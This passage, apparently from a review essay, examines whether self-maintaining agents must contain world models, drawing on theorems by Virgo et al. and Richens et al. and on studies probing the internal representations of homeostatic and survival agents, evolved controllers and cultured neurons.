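In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) divided a robot into activities that run in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and movement, rather than into units that pass representations to one another. A series of mobile robots with this design worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Richens and colleagues summarise the underlying view as the claim that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at an obstacle again whenever it needs to has no reason to store the obstacle's position.

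Getting around an office is not self-maintenance, so the robots do not show whether self-maintaining machines need a model of the world. But the lamp-following robot could also work without one, and researchers have evolved many simple simulated agents that do their tasks with no obvious model. Anyone defending Conant and Ashby's slogan has to account for these systems.

### Beliefs that an observer can assign

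Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, defend the claim that self-maintenance requires a model by changing what counts as a model. On their account, an agent has a model if an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that change sensibly as the agent acts and senses.

An agent in state $x$ takes an action $r(x)$. The environment, in state $y$, responds by moving to a new state and returning a sensor reading $s$. The agent then moves to the state $u(x, s)$. Nothing is random, so the pair $(x, y)$ determines everything that follows.

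Now suppose food is always on the left or always on the right. The agent remembers one side and goes there. It switches its memory to the other side only if it finds no food.

| Memory | Food | What the agent finds | Next memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Food | Left |
| Right | Right | Food | Right |
| Left | Right | Nothing | Right |
| Right | Left | Nothing | Left |

The observer chooses a *good set* $G$, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. Here $G$ is "memory matches food", which covers the first two rows. A *regulating set* $R$ is a non-empty collection of combinations inside the good set that the system never leaves once it enters. The first two rows also form a regulating set, because each leads back to itself. An agent is a *good regulator* if it has a regulating set.

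The *belief map* then assigns to each agent state the environment states that accompany it in the regulating set:

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

So $\psi(\text{left})$ contains only "food on the left", and $\psi(\text{right})$ contains only "food on the right". Each memory receives the matching belief.

The interpretation is consistent only if the agent's beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. A reasonable person would start with the environment states they considered possible, discard any that could not have produced the latest reading, and work out what each remaining state would have become. The agent's next belief must include all of these resulting states, though it may include others, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget. For example, an agent that remembers "left", goes left and finds food should still believe that the food is on the left, and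 it does.

Virgo and colleagues prove that the belief map is consistent if the system never leaves $R$, and that the reverse also holds. They define a second map in the same way from the good set, $\phi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in G \,\}$, which lists the environment states that would satisfy the agent's goal. Since $R$ lies inside $G$, every state the agent considers possible satisfies its goal. An agent is therefore a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as consistently believing that its goal is being met. The proof is short because "$y$ is in $\psi(x)$" and "$(x, y)$ is in $R$" mean the same thing.

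The theorem does not use the agent's switch after an empty trip, although the switch looks like the best evidence that the agent's memory is a belief. If the agent believes that the food is on the left, an empty left side is impossible under that belief, and the consistency condition permits any belief after an impossible reading. An agent that never switched would have the same regulating set and be assigned the same beliefs, though it would starve if its memory were wrong at the start.

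### Regulating oneself

The theorem also covers a system that regulates itself, because the good set can refer to the agent's own condition alone. For example, the food-seeking agent could have an energy level that is full after a successful trip and low after an empty one, and the good set could be "energy is full", wherever the food is. If the memory is wrong, the next trip fails and energy drops, so a regulating set can contain only combinations in which the memory matches the food's location. An agent with full energy and a memory of "left" is therefore assigned the belief that the food is on the left, although the observer's goal refers only to energy.

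This is how Virgo and colleagues arrive at what they call an informal corollary, that every system that regulates itself well must have a model of its environment. It sounds like exactly what someone hoping to read a self-maintaining machine would want. But the model depends on choices that the observer makes. Go back to the agent without an energy level, and suppose the observer decides that one empty trip is acceptable and counts all four combinations of memory and food as good. Several regulating sets now fit, including these:

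| Regulating set the observer picks | Belief when memory is "left" | Belief when memory is "right" |
|---|---|---|
| The two matching combinations | Food is on the left | Food is on the right |
| All four combinations | Food could be on either side | Food could be on either side |
| Memory left with food left, and nothing else | Food is on the left | No consistent belief |

The agent is the same in every row. Virgo and colleagues think it makes sense to ask which interpretation is correct only if the question is about something outside the system, such as what its designer intended. They add that the choice is not arbitrary, because the system's behaviour has to support it. For example, no observer could pick the two mismatched combinations as a regulating set, because the agent leaves them after one trip.

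The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has a single state, senses nothing and does nothing. Because the doorstop holds the door open, an observer can credit it with an unchanging belief that the door is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no particular reason to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose assigned beliefs would narrow with each discovery. They expect many systems of interest to fall between the two.

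A machine can maintain itself with almost no internal model of the world. A robot that never leaves its charger keeps its battery full for as long as the mains supply lasts, and the theorem by Virgo and colleagues lets an observer credit it with a permanent belief that the power is on. Probing the robot would not reveal that belief, because nothing inside it changes with the power while its battery stays full. For this reason, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

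The theorem is also little help to someone who does not yet understand an agent. To write down a regulating set, the observer must already know how the agent and its environment behave together, and the beliefs are then a restatement of that knowledge. The theorem requires regulation to last indefinitely, so the simulated survival agents described earlier, which usually die before their episodes end, would not count as good regulators. Virgo and colleagues work with systems without randomness, and say it is not obvious how to extend the result to systems with it.

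### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about more capable agents. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state. This definition covers the effects of actions, which Li and colleagues left for later work.

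The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action, given its history and goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal may also allow alternative sequences. In one example, a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charging station, which is a goal of depth 3. The agent's failure rate $\delta$ is relative to the best possible agent, so if the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

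If the agent's failure rate is at most $\delta$ for every goal up to depth $n$, an investigator can calculate each transition probability from the policy alone. If $\hat{p}$ is the estimate of $p$, its error is limited by

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

| True probability | Goal depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
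| 0.5 | 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 201 | 0 | 0.01 |

Even an agent that fails often must carry accurate information about its environment if it can handle long enough goals. This accuracy is harder to guarantee for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01 and the agent handles goals with 51 sub-goals, the error can be twice the probability itself. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of that probability, the agent would have to be competent at goals with 19,801 sub-goals.

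### Extracting the model

The extraction works by making the agent choose between two bets. Suppose a robot that tries to drive up a wet ramp succeeds with probability 0.3, and an investigator who doesn't know this wants to find out. The investigator gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left first, then make ten attempts at the ramp, of which at most $k$ succeed;
- turn right first, then make ten attempts, of which more than $k$ succeed.

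The robot can't pursue both, so its first turn reveals which one it is pursuing. The investigator repeats the question for each value of $k$ from 0 upwards. The chance of at most two successes is 38%, so a perfect robot turns right when $k$ is 2. The chance of at most three is 65%, so it turns left when $k$ is 3. Dividing 3 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.3. The estimate is exactly right by luck, since any probability from about 0.26 to 0.35 would have made the robot switch at the same point. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, because each attempt needs two sub-goals (getting back to the ramp and then succeeding or failing) and the first turn adds one more.

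The same procedure can miss rare events. If driving up the ramp jams a wheel once in a hundred attempts, the chance of no jams in 25 attempts is 78%. The robot therefore prefers "at most $k$ jams" even when $k$ is 0, so the investigator estimates the probability of a jam as 0. The robot would make the same choices for any probability up to about 0.027. An operator who relied on the extracted model would conclude that the wheel never jams.

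Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. At every level of training and every goal depth, all the agents failed completely at some goals. This broke the theorem's assumptions, so the formal bound guaranteed nothing, but the method still worked. The table gives the average error in the extracted probabilities.

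| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Asking about longer goals reduced the error up to a depth of about 50 and very little after that, whereas more training kept reducing it. The remaining error probably came from gaps in the agents' own knowledge. With 10,000 random steps and 100 combinations of state and action, an agent would have tried each combination about 100 times, too few to learn its outcomes precisely.

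However, these agents had explicit world models. Each learned transition probabilities from its training data and planned with them. The extraction method used only the agents' choices, so the experiment is good evidence that the method can recover an existing model. The experiment gives no evidence that an agent built without a model would develop one, which is the case where the theorem would be most surprising.

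### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem gives nothing useful for goals of depth 1, where an agent is concerned only with the immediate result of its next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method could do better. Suppose a cold robot can turn on a heater or move into the sun. It should choose the heater if the heater works 90% of the time and the sun 80%, and also if the figures are 20% and 10%. To act perfectly, the robot needs to know only which option is better, so its choices don't reveal how likely either one is to work.

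Many self-maintaining reactions could be of this kind, including the lamp-following robot's. Richens and colleagues conclude that any route to general agents requires learning a model, and present this as an answer to Brooks. But a robot with a few fixed activities isn't a general agent, so Brooks's robots don't contradict the theorem.

### Agents that cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For the result to hold, an agent that acts at random must have a failure rate below one half. Otherwise it could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, which would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. The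 guarantee is also weaker. With a true probability of 0.5, goals of depth 51 and no failures, the error can reach 0.18 instead of 0.10.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent does not act at random. The goal "at most three successes in ten attempts" covers every order in which those successes could occur, whereas Cifuentes offers the agent just two sequences, such as one success or a run of failures. At the wet ramp, the probability of one success is 0.3, compared with 0.34 for three failures in a row and 0.24 for four. A perfect robot would therefore prefer three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. Those two choices place the probability of success between 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than the ten-attempt method gave.

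The result for partly hidden environments is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so an agent can achieve them as well as possible by wandering at random until it happens to be in the right place. The agent needs knowledge only for its first decision, which is choosing the bet more likely to win. It may even achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes suspects that the result could fail if slow success counted for less.

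It can also fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world. If every state looks the same to the agent, it can achieve such goals perfectly without knowing anything about the true state. A self-maintaining robot that has learned to keep its battery gauge high has this kind of goal. If the gauge sticks at "full", the robot can keep meeting the goal while the battery runs down.

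### Applying the theorems to a homeostatic agent

Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies directly to self-maintenance but allows the model to be trivial. Richens and colleagues' theorem guarantees an informative model, but most homeostatic agents do not meet its conditions because they have a single fixed goal, to keep their drive low, and cannot be asked to choose between two bets about a ramp.

Survival might nevertheless force an agent to become general. Richens and colleagues suggest that if an animal had to solve these either-or tasks at the first attempt, perhaps because failure could kill it, it would have to learn a world model. How far this applies to a self-maintaining agent depends on how varied its dangers are. A robot that moves between one charger and one corridor faces very few such choices and could get by with a few reactions, while one that must find power, shade and repairs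 in an unfamiliar city faces many more. Training a homeostatic agent with many different set values could bring it closer to the theorem's conditions, but its goals would still concern its own state, not every part of its surroundings.

An investigator using the extraction method would also need a complete list of states before asking the first question. Even the small test environment has 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate. One of the simulated survival agents described earlier sees a grid of 99 squares, and if each square had only two possible contents, there would be about $6 \times 10^{29}$ different views. The answers also would not reveal how the agent itself divides up the world. If the investigator described the delivery robot's surroundings as carpet, gravel and ramps, the extracted model would give probabilities for those categories and omit the robot's own category, surfaces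 that heat the motors. The theorem therefore has no bearing on whether a machine's categories are alien to people.

The extracted model also describes the true environment, and the investigator can infer that environment only because the agent is competent. To predict the agent's mistakes, people need to know what it gets wrong, as with the animal that overestimates saccharin. Richens and colleagues show that the method can recover the agent's own model if the investigator assumes that the agent's choices fit that model closely, instead of assuming that the agent is competent. But this assumes that the agent has a model, which was the point in question.

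Finally, neither theorem specifies how a machine stores its model. Richens and colleagues point out that a network computes its policy from its internal activity, so the information must be somewhere in that activity. It need not be in one place. A robot could store a long list that gives a first turn for each pair of bets. If the entries for the ramp changed from right to left at three successes, the investigator would recover a probability of 0.3. No single entry represents that probability, so an engineer who wanted the robot to treat the ramp as safer would have to rewrite the entries one by one. Before any such change, another robot could behave identically but store 0.3 in a single unit and compute all its choices from it. The engineer could then change those choices together by adjusting that unit.

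## What has been found inside agents built to maintain themselves

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out how it stores what it knows. The most thorough study of this kind examined a very small agent that does not maintain itself.

### An evolved agent explained in full

Randall Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), studied a simulated agent that slides left and right while objects fall towards it one at a time. Its task is to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven distance sensors fan out above it, and its controller has 14 neurons: seven for sensing, five in the middle and two for the motors. In networks of this type, the activity $y_i$ of a neuron changes continuously:

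$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i$$

Here $I_i$ is the input from the sensors, $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$, $\theta_j$ is a bias, $\sigma$ squashes activity into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau_i$ sets how quickly neuron $i$ responds. An evolutionary search chose the connection strengths, biases and response times. It scored each controller by how close the agent ended up to the circles and how far from the diamonds.

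The successful agent moves under the object, scans back and forth beneath it, and then either settles there or veers away. To find out when it decides, Beer swapped one shape for the other during the fall. After an early swap the agent responded to the new shape, and after a late one it mostly carried on as before, with no single moment of decision in between.

Beer explained this by treating the agent and the falling object as one system, without needing to assume an inner picture of a circle or a diamond. At any instant, the sensor readings determine a state towards which the middle neurons tend. As the agent moves, the readings change, and so does that state, usually before the neurons reach it. Beer worked out which way the agent tends to move at each position relative to each shape, and showed how these tendencies combine to produce a catch or an escape.

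The agent's neurons must still carry some information about the shape, because the agent's later movements depend on the shape. But some of the information is in the agent's position relative to the object, and a probe that read only the neurons would miss that part.

Beer's agent evolved to perform a task, not to survive. It has no energy store, and missing a circle only lowers the score that the search gives its controller. The agent shows that people can fully explain how a tiny network controls a body, but it leaves open how a need for energy would affect such a network.

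### Walking and eating without a reward for either

Homeostatic agents have such needs, and Yoshida has built a series of them with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to choose actions. The agents of Yoshida (2018) learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilise their essential variables, in some environments from visual input. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared reward definitions and found that rewarding the fall in drive worked best. In *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) worked on scaling the approach to richer sensory input and continuous control of movement.

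*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, by Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), describes a four-legged agent with eight joints that must balance two imaginary nutrients, red and blue. The agent senses its posture and joints, the distance to red and blue food balls in each direction, and its own nutrient levels. The target for both levels is 0, and the agent dies if either rises above 1 or falls below −1. Each level falls by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball adds 0.1. An agent that starts at 0 and never eats lasts about 6,700 steps, or five and a half minutes of simulated time.

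The agent's reward is the reduction in its drive, minus small penalties for tilting its body and using force. The reward has no term for walking or food, so the agent has to learn that moving its legs in a certain way leads to food balls, and that food balls reduce the drive. The penalties give it some help, since they favour an upright body from the start.

Yoshida and colleagues then borrowed a test from nutritional biology. In this test, researchers give an animal a single food with the wrong balance of nutrients and measure how much it eats. Species differ in how they trade off eating too much of one nutrient against eating too little of another. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of a red and a blue nutrient, and its only food contains twice as much red as blue. The table shows where it would stop eating under several rules.

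| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to the target | 12 | 6 |
| Make the excess of red equal the shortage of blue | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Get close, with blue errors weighted 4 to 1 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Get close, with blue errors weighted 16 to 1 | 18 | 9 |
| Meet the blue target and ignore red | 20 | 10 |

Agents whose two nutrients ran down independently followed the first rule fairly closely. Agents with the same reward, but whose bodies used a surplus of one nutrient to cover a shortage of the other, followed the second. Agents whose bodies discarded any surplus of red ignored it. When Yoshida and colleagues kept the first kind of body and raised the weight on blue in steps from 1 to 16, the agents' diets moved from the first rule towards the last.

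This is good evidence for a limited kind of predictability. The designers knew the drive formula and the metabolism, and from these they could tell roughly what an agent would eat over 8,000 steps without examining its network. (The averages include only agents that survived the test, and on some unbalanced foods too few survived to give a result.)

The agents' mistakes were harder to foresee. In training, blue balls contained blue nutrient and red balls contained red. In the test, every ball had the same mixture whatever its colour. When the mixture was mostly red, agents short of blue nutrient still went after blue balls, and took in more red than the rule predicted. They had learned to rely on colour, much as an animal relies on sweetness. Yoshida and colleagues inferred this from the agents' behaviour and did not analyse the network itself.

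The policy network has no memory, which limits what could have been found inside it. It computes each movement only from what the agent senses at that moment. It may contain useful intermediate states, such as "short of blue with a blue ball to the left", but it can't keep a map of where the agent has been.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) describes a task that calls for memory. At each step, an agent either rests or tries one of three places, one of which provides food 90% of the time. The food has a 1% chance of moving to another place at each step. The agent's energy falls by 0.05 per step and a meal adds 0.12, so it would starve after 20 steps without food, but it would also die if it ate at every opportunity. It senses only its energy and its last action.

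Agents with a recurrent network that received both their energy reading and their last action survived far longer than a version that didn't receive its last action. They did even better with four recent energy readings instead of one, probably because a change in energy shows whether the last choice helped. After a rest, neither the energy readings nor the last action indicates where the food was, so an agent that goes straight back to the right place must have kept the location in its recurrent state.

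A representation of the food's location would be easy to look for here, because there are only three possible locations. An investigator could train a probe to read the location during a rest, then copy in the activity from a run with food somewhere else and see where the agent goes. Yoshida reports how long the agents survived and shows examples of their choices, but does not analyse the recurrent state. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* discusses whether agents with homeostasis as their objective could acquire a world model through such internal dynamics. It proposes a hypothetical architecture but reports no experiment.

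Yoshida and colleagues' review of homeostatic reinforcement learning describes a different design, by Dulberg and colleagues, in which an agent consists of several sub-agents. Each sub-agent learns to satisfy one need and competes with the others to select the next action. An observer might be able to tell which need an action serves, but not how the sub-agent that selected it represents its surroundings.

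### Looking inside agents that have to survive

Researchers have looked inside agents that must survive but are rewarded in other ways. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) built an agent that moves through a three-dimensional field and sees it as an ordinary camera image. Ten kinds of object raise or lower the agent's satiety, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls steadily. The agent dies when it reaches 0. Its reward at every frame is its current satiety, so it has no set value to return to, and more satiety always earns more reward, up to the maximum of 100.

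Sokoloski and colleagues compared agents with and without memory, and with and without a direct reading of satiety. They examined each network's *value estimate*, its forecast of future reward. In agents with memory, this estimate tracked satiety even without a direct reading, apparently because the agents inferred their satiety from what they had eaten. Agents with neither memory nor a reading couldn't do this.

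Agents with a direct satiety reading often stopped in front of food when they were nearly full and waited until they could eat it without waste. Agents that had only worked out their satiety using memory didn't wait, and they wasted more food than agents with neither memory nor a reading.

The training method may explain this. The value estimate and the choice of action are separate readouts from the same internal state, and the value estimate is used only to guide training. The network could therefore represent satiety because the value estimate depends on it, even if satiety has little influence on what the agent does. A probe would detect hunger, but an operator who used it to predict when the agent would stop eating would often be wrong.

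Sokoloski and colleagues also tested how well two quantities that people understand, satiety and the time until the next meal, explained the agents' value estimates. For agents that had a satiety reading but no memory, these quantities explained about three-quarters of the variation in the estimate. For agents with memory, they explained only a moderate share. Sokoloski and colleagues concluded that other features relevant to the task drove the rest, but left identifying those features to future work. The features may well be ordinary, such as food that the agent saw a moment ago.

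The survival agent with four needs in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* has a larger network, with 512 recurrent units, and operates in an arena of 96 by 96 squares. It explores in widening loops, then returns directly to places where it has found food, and eats about once every 95 steps. A version without recurrence did much worse, which suggests that the agent relies on memory. To find out what the recurrent state contains, the experimenters trained linear decoders to read the agent's past, present and future positions from it. They trained each decoder on the first three-quarters of an episode and tested it on the rest.

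In some runs the experimenters also trained the agent to report its own position. In large arenas, agents without this training performed worse, which the experimenters attribute to the agents' inability to predict where they were. So at least in this case, training an agent to be more readable also made it more capable. But when an agent's position is readable because designers trained it to be, the result doesn't show what survival alone would have produced. Decoding the position also doesn't show whether the agent uses it to steer.

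The paper's description of the reward does not match its formula. The paper describes the reward as positive only when health, food, drink and energy are all above half, but under the formula the agent earns 0.5 per step when all four are above half, 0.3 when one is low and 0.1 when two are low. Someone who relied on the description would expect the agent to treat a single shortage as much more urgent than the formula makes it.

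*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (Hayes, 2026) comes closer to combining probes with interventions. The agents search a 7-by-7 grid for three items of food while avoiding three threats. They sense rough directions to the nearest food and threat, their energy, the time elapsed and whether they are standing on food. An episode ends after 40 steps, or earlier if the agent runs out of energy or finishes the food. The reward is mainly for eating, with penalties for threats and failed attempts to eat, so energy constrains the task but the agent isn't rewarded for regulating it.

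Hayes could partly predict from an agent's early internal activity whether it would go on to eat everything safely and efficiently. The best probe scored 0.802, meaning it would rank a successful episode above an unsuccessful one about 80% of the time. Specific coming events, such as an encounter with a threat, were harder to predict. Low energy was still easy to detect after Hayes removed the features that explicitly concern energy. This is not very surprising, because the agents sense their energy directly and it can leave traces throughout the network. Elapsed time could also indicate low energy if energy tends to run down during an episode.

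Hayes then altered the trained agents' memory, their senses and the mechanisms that adjust their activity to their energy. These changes affected behaviour, the probes' predictions or both, and Hayes concludes that the internal states are "partly causally involved" in control. The evidence supports this modest claim, but it doesn't show that any particular state represents low energy, because disrupting an agent's whole memory will usually change what it does, whatever the memory contains.

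Idei, Suzuki and Yamashita (2026), in *Awareness of being*, changed a single number, $W$, in an agent that models mindfulness and mind-wandering. The agent is built to regulate its energy, and it minimises free energy. $W$ sets how strongly the agent weights its expectations relative to its senses. Its network has separate modules for energy, body position and external cues, and higher modules that combine them.

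With a low $W$, the state of the energy module changed more from step to step. With a high $W$, the modules for position and external cues changed more, and the agent's imagined position wandered. This pattern held across ten trained networks. It shows which modules respond to $W$, and these are easy to name because the designers chose which sense each one receives. It doesn't show what any particular state within a module stands for, because $W$ acts on all of them at once. Idei and colleagues also held the agent's energy input constant during the experiment, so the agent had nothing to maintain.

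None of these studies copied a homeostatic agent's internal activity from when it was hungry to when it was full to see whether the agent would then seek food. Researchers have studied the behaviour of the agents with the clearest homeostatic rewards in detail, but have hardly examined their networks. The agents whose networks they have probed mostly have a different reward. There is still almost no direct evidence that self-maintenance makes an agent's representations either familiar or alien.

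The field's standards partly explain the gap. Candia-Rivera proposes four measurable requirements for a self-regulating machine: it should track its own condition, keep that condition within bounds, adjust its learning or choices to its uncertainty, and change its subgoals as its condition changes. An agent could meet all four requirements without anyone examining what it has learned about the world.

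### Agents that keep their options open

Some agents stay alive without any reward for internal variables. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed that an agent should simply try to act in as many different ways as possible over its future. This is the *maximum occupancy principle*. The value of a state $s$ is

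$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big[\alpha H(A_t \mid s_t) + \beta H(S_{t+1} \mid s_t, A_t)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, $A_t$ is the agent's action and $S_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the agent values variety in its actions and in their results. An agent can have high empowerment while standing still, but a maximum occupancy agent has to make use of its options.

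A dead agent has no options, so it collects no reward. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that can always choose freely among four actions collects $\ln 4 = 1.39$ per step, for a discounted total of 139. The agent therefore avoids starvation without a reward for eating. In one simulation, an agent roamed through four connected rooms and returned to food often enough to survive. In other simulations, agents balanced a pole on a cart while moving in varied ways, or escaped a predator.

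Survival is only a means for this agent, so it will accept some risk of death for a wider choice of actions. Suppose one region offers four actions at each step with a 1% chance of death, and another offers two actions with no danger. The dangerous region is worth $1.39/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99) = 69.7$ and the safe one is worth $0.69/(1 - 0.99) = 69.3$, so the agent slightly prefers the dangerous region.

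In small worlds, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues could calculate the value of every state and the exact probability of every action. There is no learned network to interpret, so an observer can know everything about how the agent chooses. Its next action is still hard to predict because the agent is designed to randomise, but people can predict that it will usually avoid states that leave it with no further options. The calculation is too large for a simulated four-legged body, so neural networks approximate it, and the published analysis covers how the body moves, not what those networks represent.

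### Neurons in a dish

Living neurons do maintain themselves, but they are much harder to observe. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected cortical cells to a simplified version of Pong. The cells came from mice and from human stem cells, and were grown on a chip covered with electrodes. One group of electrodes stimulated the cells to indicate where the ball was, and the cells' activity in other regions moved the paddle.

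The cells received a short, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of irregular stimulation when it missed. This design came from the free energy principle. If neurons tend to make their input more predictable, as the principle holds, they should come to behave in ways that avoid the irregular stimulation. Technicians kept the cells fed throughout, so the cells' survival did not depend on how well they played.

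Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remainder. Rallies became longer in cultures that received both kinds of feedback, but not in the control conditions, which included a chip without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and simulated paddles. Cultures also did not improve when silence replaced the feedback, or when the game continued after a miss without any feedback. The improvement was statistically detectable but small, and rallies remained short.

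The title caused more dispute than the data. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), Balci and colleagues objected that the experiments did not justify words such as "sentience" and "intelligence". Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which requires much less than having feelings.

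How the feedback works matters more for understanding the cells. The cells may form expectations and act to fulfil them. Or irregular stimulation may just keep disturbing the network's connections until the network happens on a pattern of activity that hits the ball more often, which makes the disturbance rarer. Rallies would get longer in either case, but only in the first would the cells have anything like a model of the game.

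In later recordings, reported in *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation within embodied in vitro neuronal networks*, Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues (2023) found that activity was closer to a critical point during play than at rest. At a critical point, activity neither dies out quickly nor spreads without limit. The difference was large enough to tell play from rest, but without feedback, being near this point was not enough for learning. These findings describe the culture as a whole, so they do not settle whether any of its activity represents the ball or its path.

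The hardware also limits what recordings can reveal. A culture has hundreds of thousands of cells, but the chip records from only about a thousand electrodes at a time, or one for every several hundred cells. Researchers can't read every cell in a living culture exactly, reset the culture to an earlier state, or run it again with one value changed, as they can with an artificial network.

### From fourteen neurons to five hundred

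A large artificial network is harder to explain than Beer's, even with complete access to it. The five middle neurons of Beer's agent have at most 25 connections among themselves. A standard recurrent layer of the type used in the survival agent with four needs has three sets of connections among its 512 units, or 786,432 connections in total. With ten levels of activity per unit, Beer's middle neurons have $10^5$ possible combinations, which a computer can easily check, while the 512-unit layer has $10^{512}$.

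The comparison exaggerates the difficulty if a large network uses only a small part of this space. Activity in many units often varies together, so a few combined quantities may describe most of it. Hayes found that such compressed descriptions of the foraging agents kept information relevant to their behaviour. This is encouraging, but it shows only what a probe can read. A stronger test would be to run an agent on the compressed activity alone and see whether it still finds food and avoids threats. If it did, researchers could analyse those few quantities as Beer analysed five neurons.

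Even then, an explanation of one network may not apply to the next. A second evolutionary search could produce a controller that moves differently to catch circles and uses its neurons in different roles. Beer's methods would still be useful, especially swapping an object partway through a trial and tracking the agent's position together with its neural activity. For a homeostatic agent, the equivalent of swapping the object would be changing its energy reading when it is halfway to the food. Anyone who understood its network should be able to predict whether it would turn back.

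## Do the learned representations match human concepts?

Researchers have hardly examined the networks of homeostatic agents, so predictions about whether these agents share human concepts rest on general theory and on studies of networks in systems that do not maintain themselves. Some arguments predict that the concepts will match because people and machines share a physical world, while others predict that they will diverge because people and machines may have different payoffs.

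### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the *natural abstraction hypothesis* in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Most of the detail in a physical system has no effect on anything far away, and a short summary captures the part that does. A tank of warm water contains an astronomical number of molecules, but their collisions quickly scramble any information about a single one. To predict how the tank will heat the room, it is enough to know the water's volume and temperature. If $X$ is the full state of the tank, $Y$ the later state of the room and $f(X)$ the summary, then

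$$I(X; Y \mid f(X)) \approx 0$$

which means that anyone who has the summary learns almost nothing more about the room from the remaining detail.

Wentworth also hypothesizes that these summaries are roughly the concepts people use, and that many kinds of learner would arrive at them. The hypothesis would apply even to a homeostatic agent that has never encountered human language. For example, an agent that has to keep its motors cool would track temperature for the same reason engineers do.

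The hypothesis does not imply that people already have all the natural concepts. People cooked and smelted for thousands of years before anyone distinguished heat from temperature. Which summaries matter also depends on the agent. Individual molecules knock a speck of dust about, so a robot that size would need details that a larger one could ignore. An agent can also ignore a natural summary that is irrelevant to its reward.

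### Do different networks converge?

If many learners arrive at the same concepts, separately trained networks should end up with similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models become more capable, their representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and the other from text. One reason they give is that each additional task rules out some of the representations that worked for the earlier ones, so fewer representations work for a model that does many tasks.

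To test this, researchers need to compare networks whose units do not correspond. They show both networks the same $n$ items, for example photographs to one and the matching captions to the other, and compare how each network relates the items to one another. One common measure, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), uses the whole pattern of relations at once. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activity, with a row for each item and each column shifted to average zero. Then

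$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two patterns match apart from rotation and scale. A local measure, *mutual nearest neighbours*, lists the $k$ items closest to each item in each network and takes the share that the two lists have in common. If a photograph of a fox has three of its ten nearest neighbours in common with its caption, it scores 0.3.

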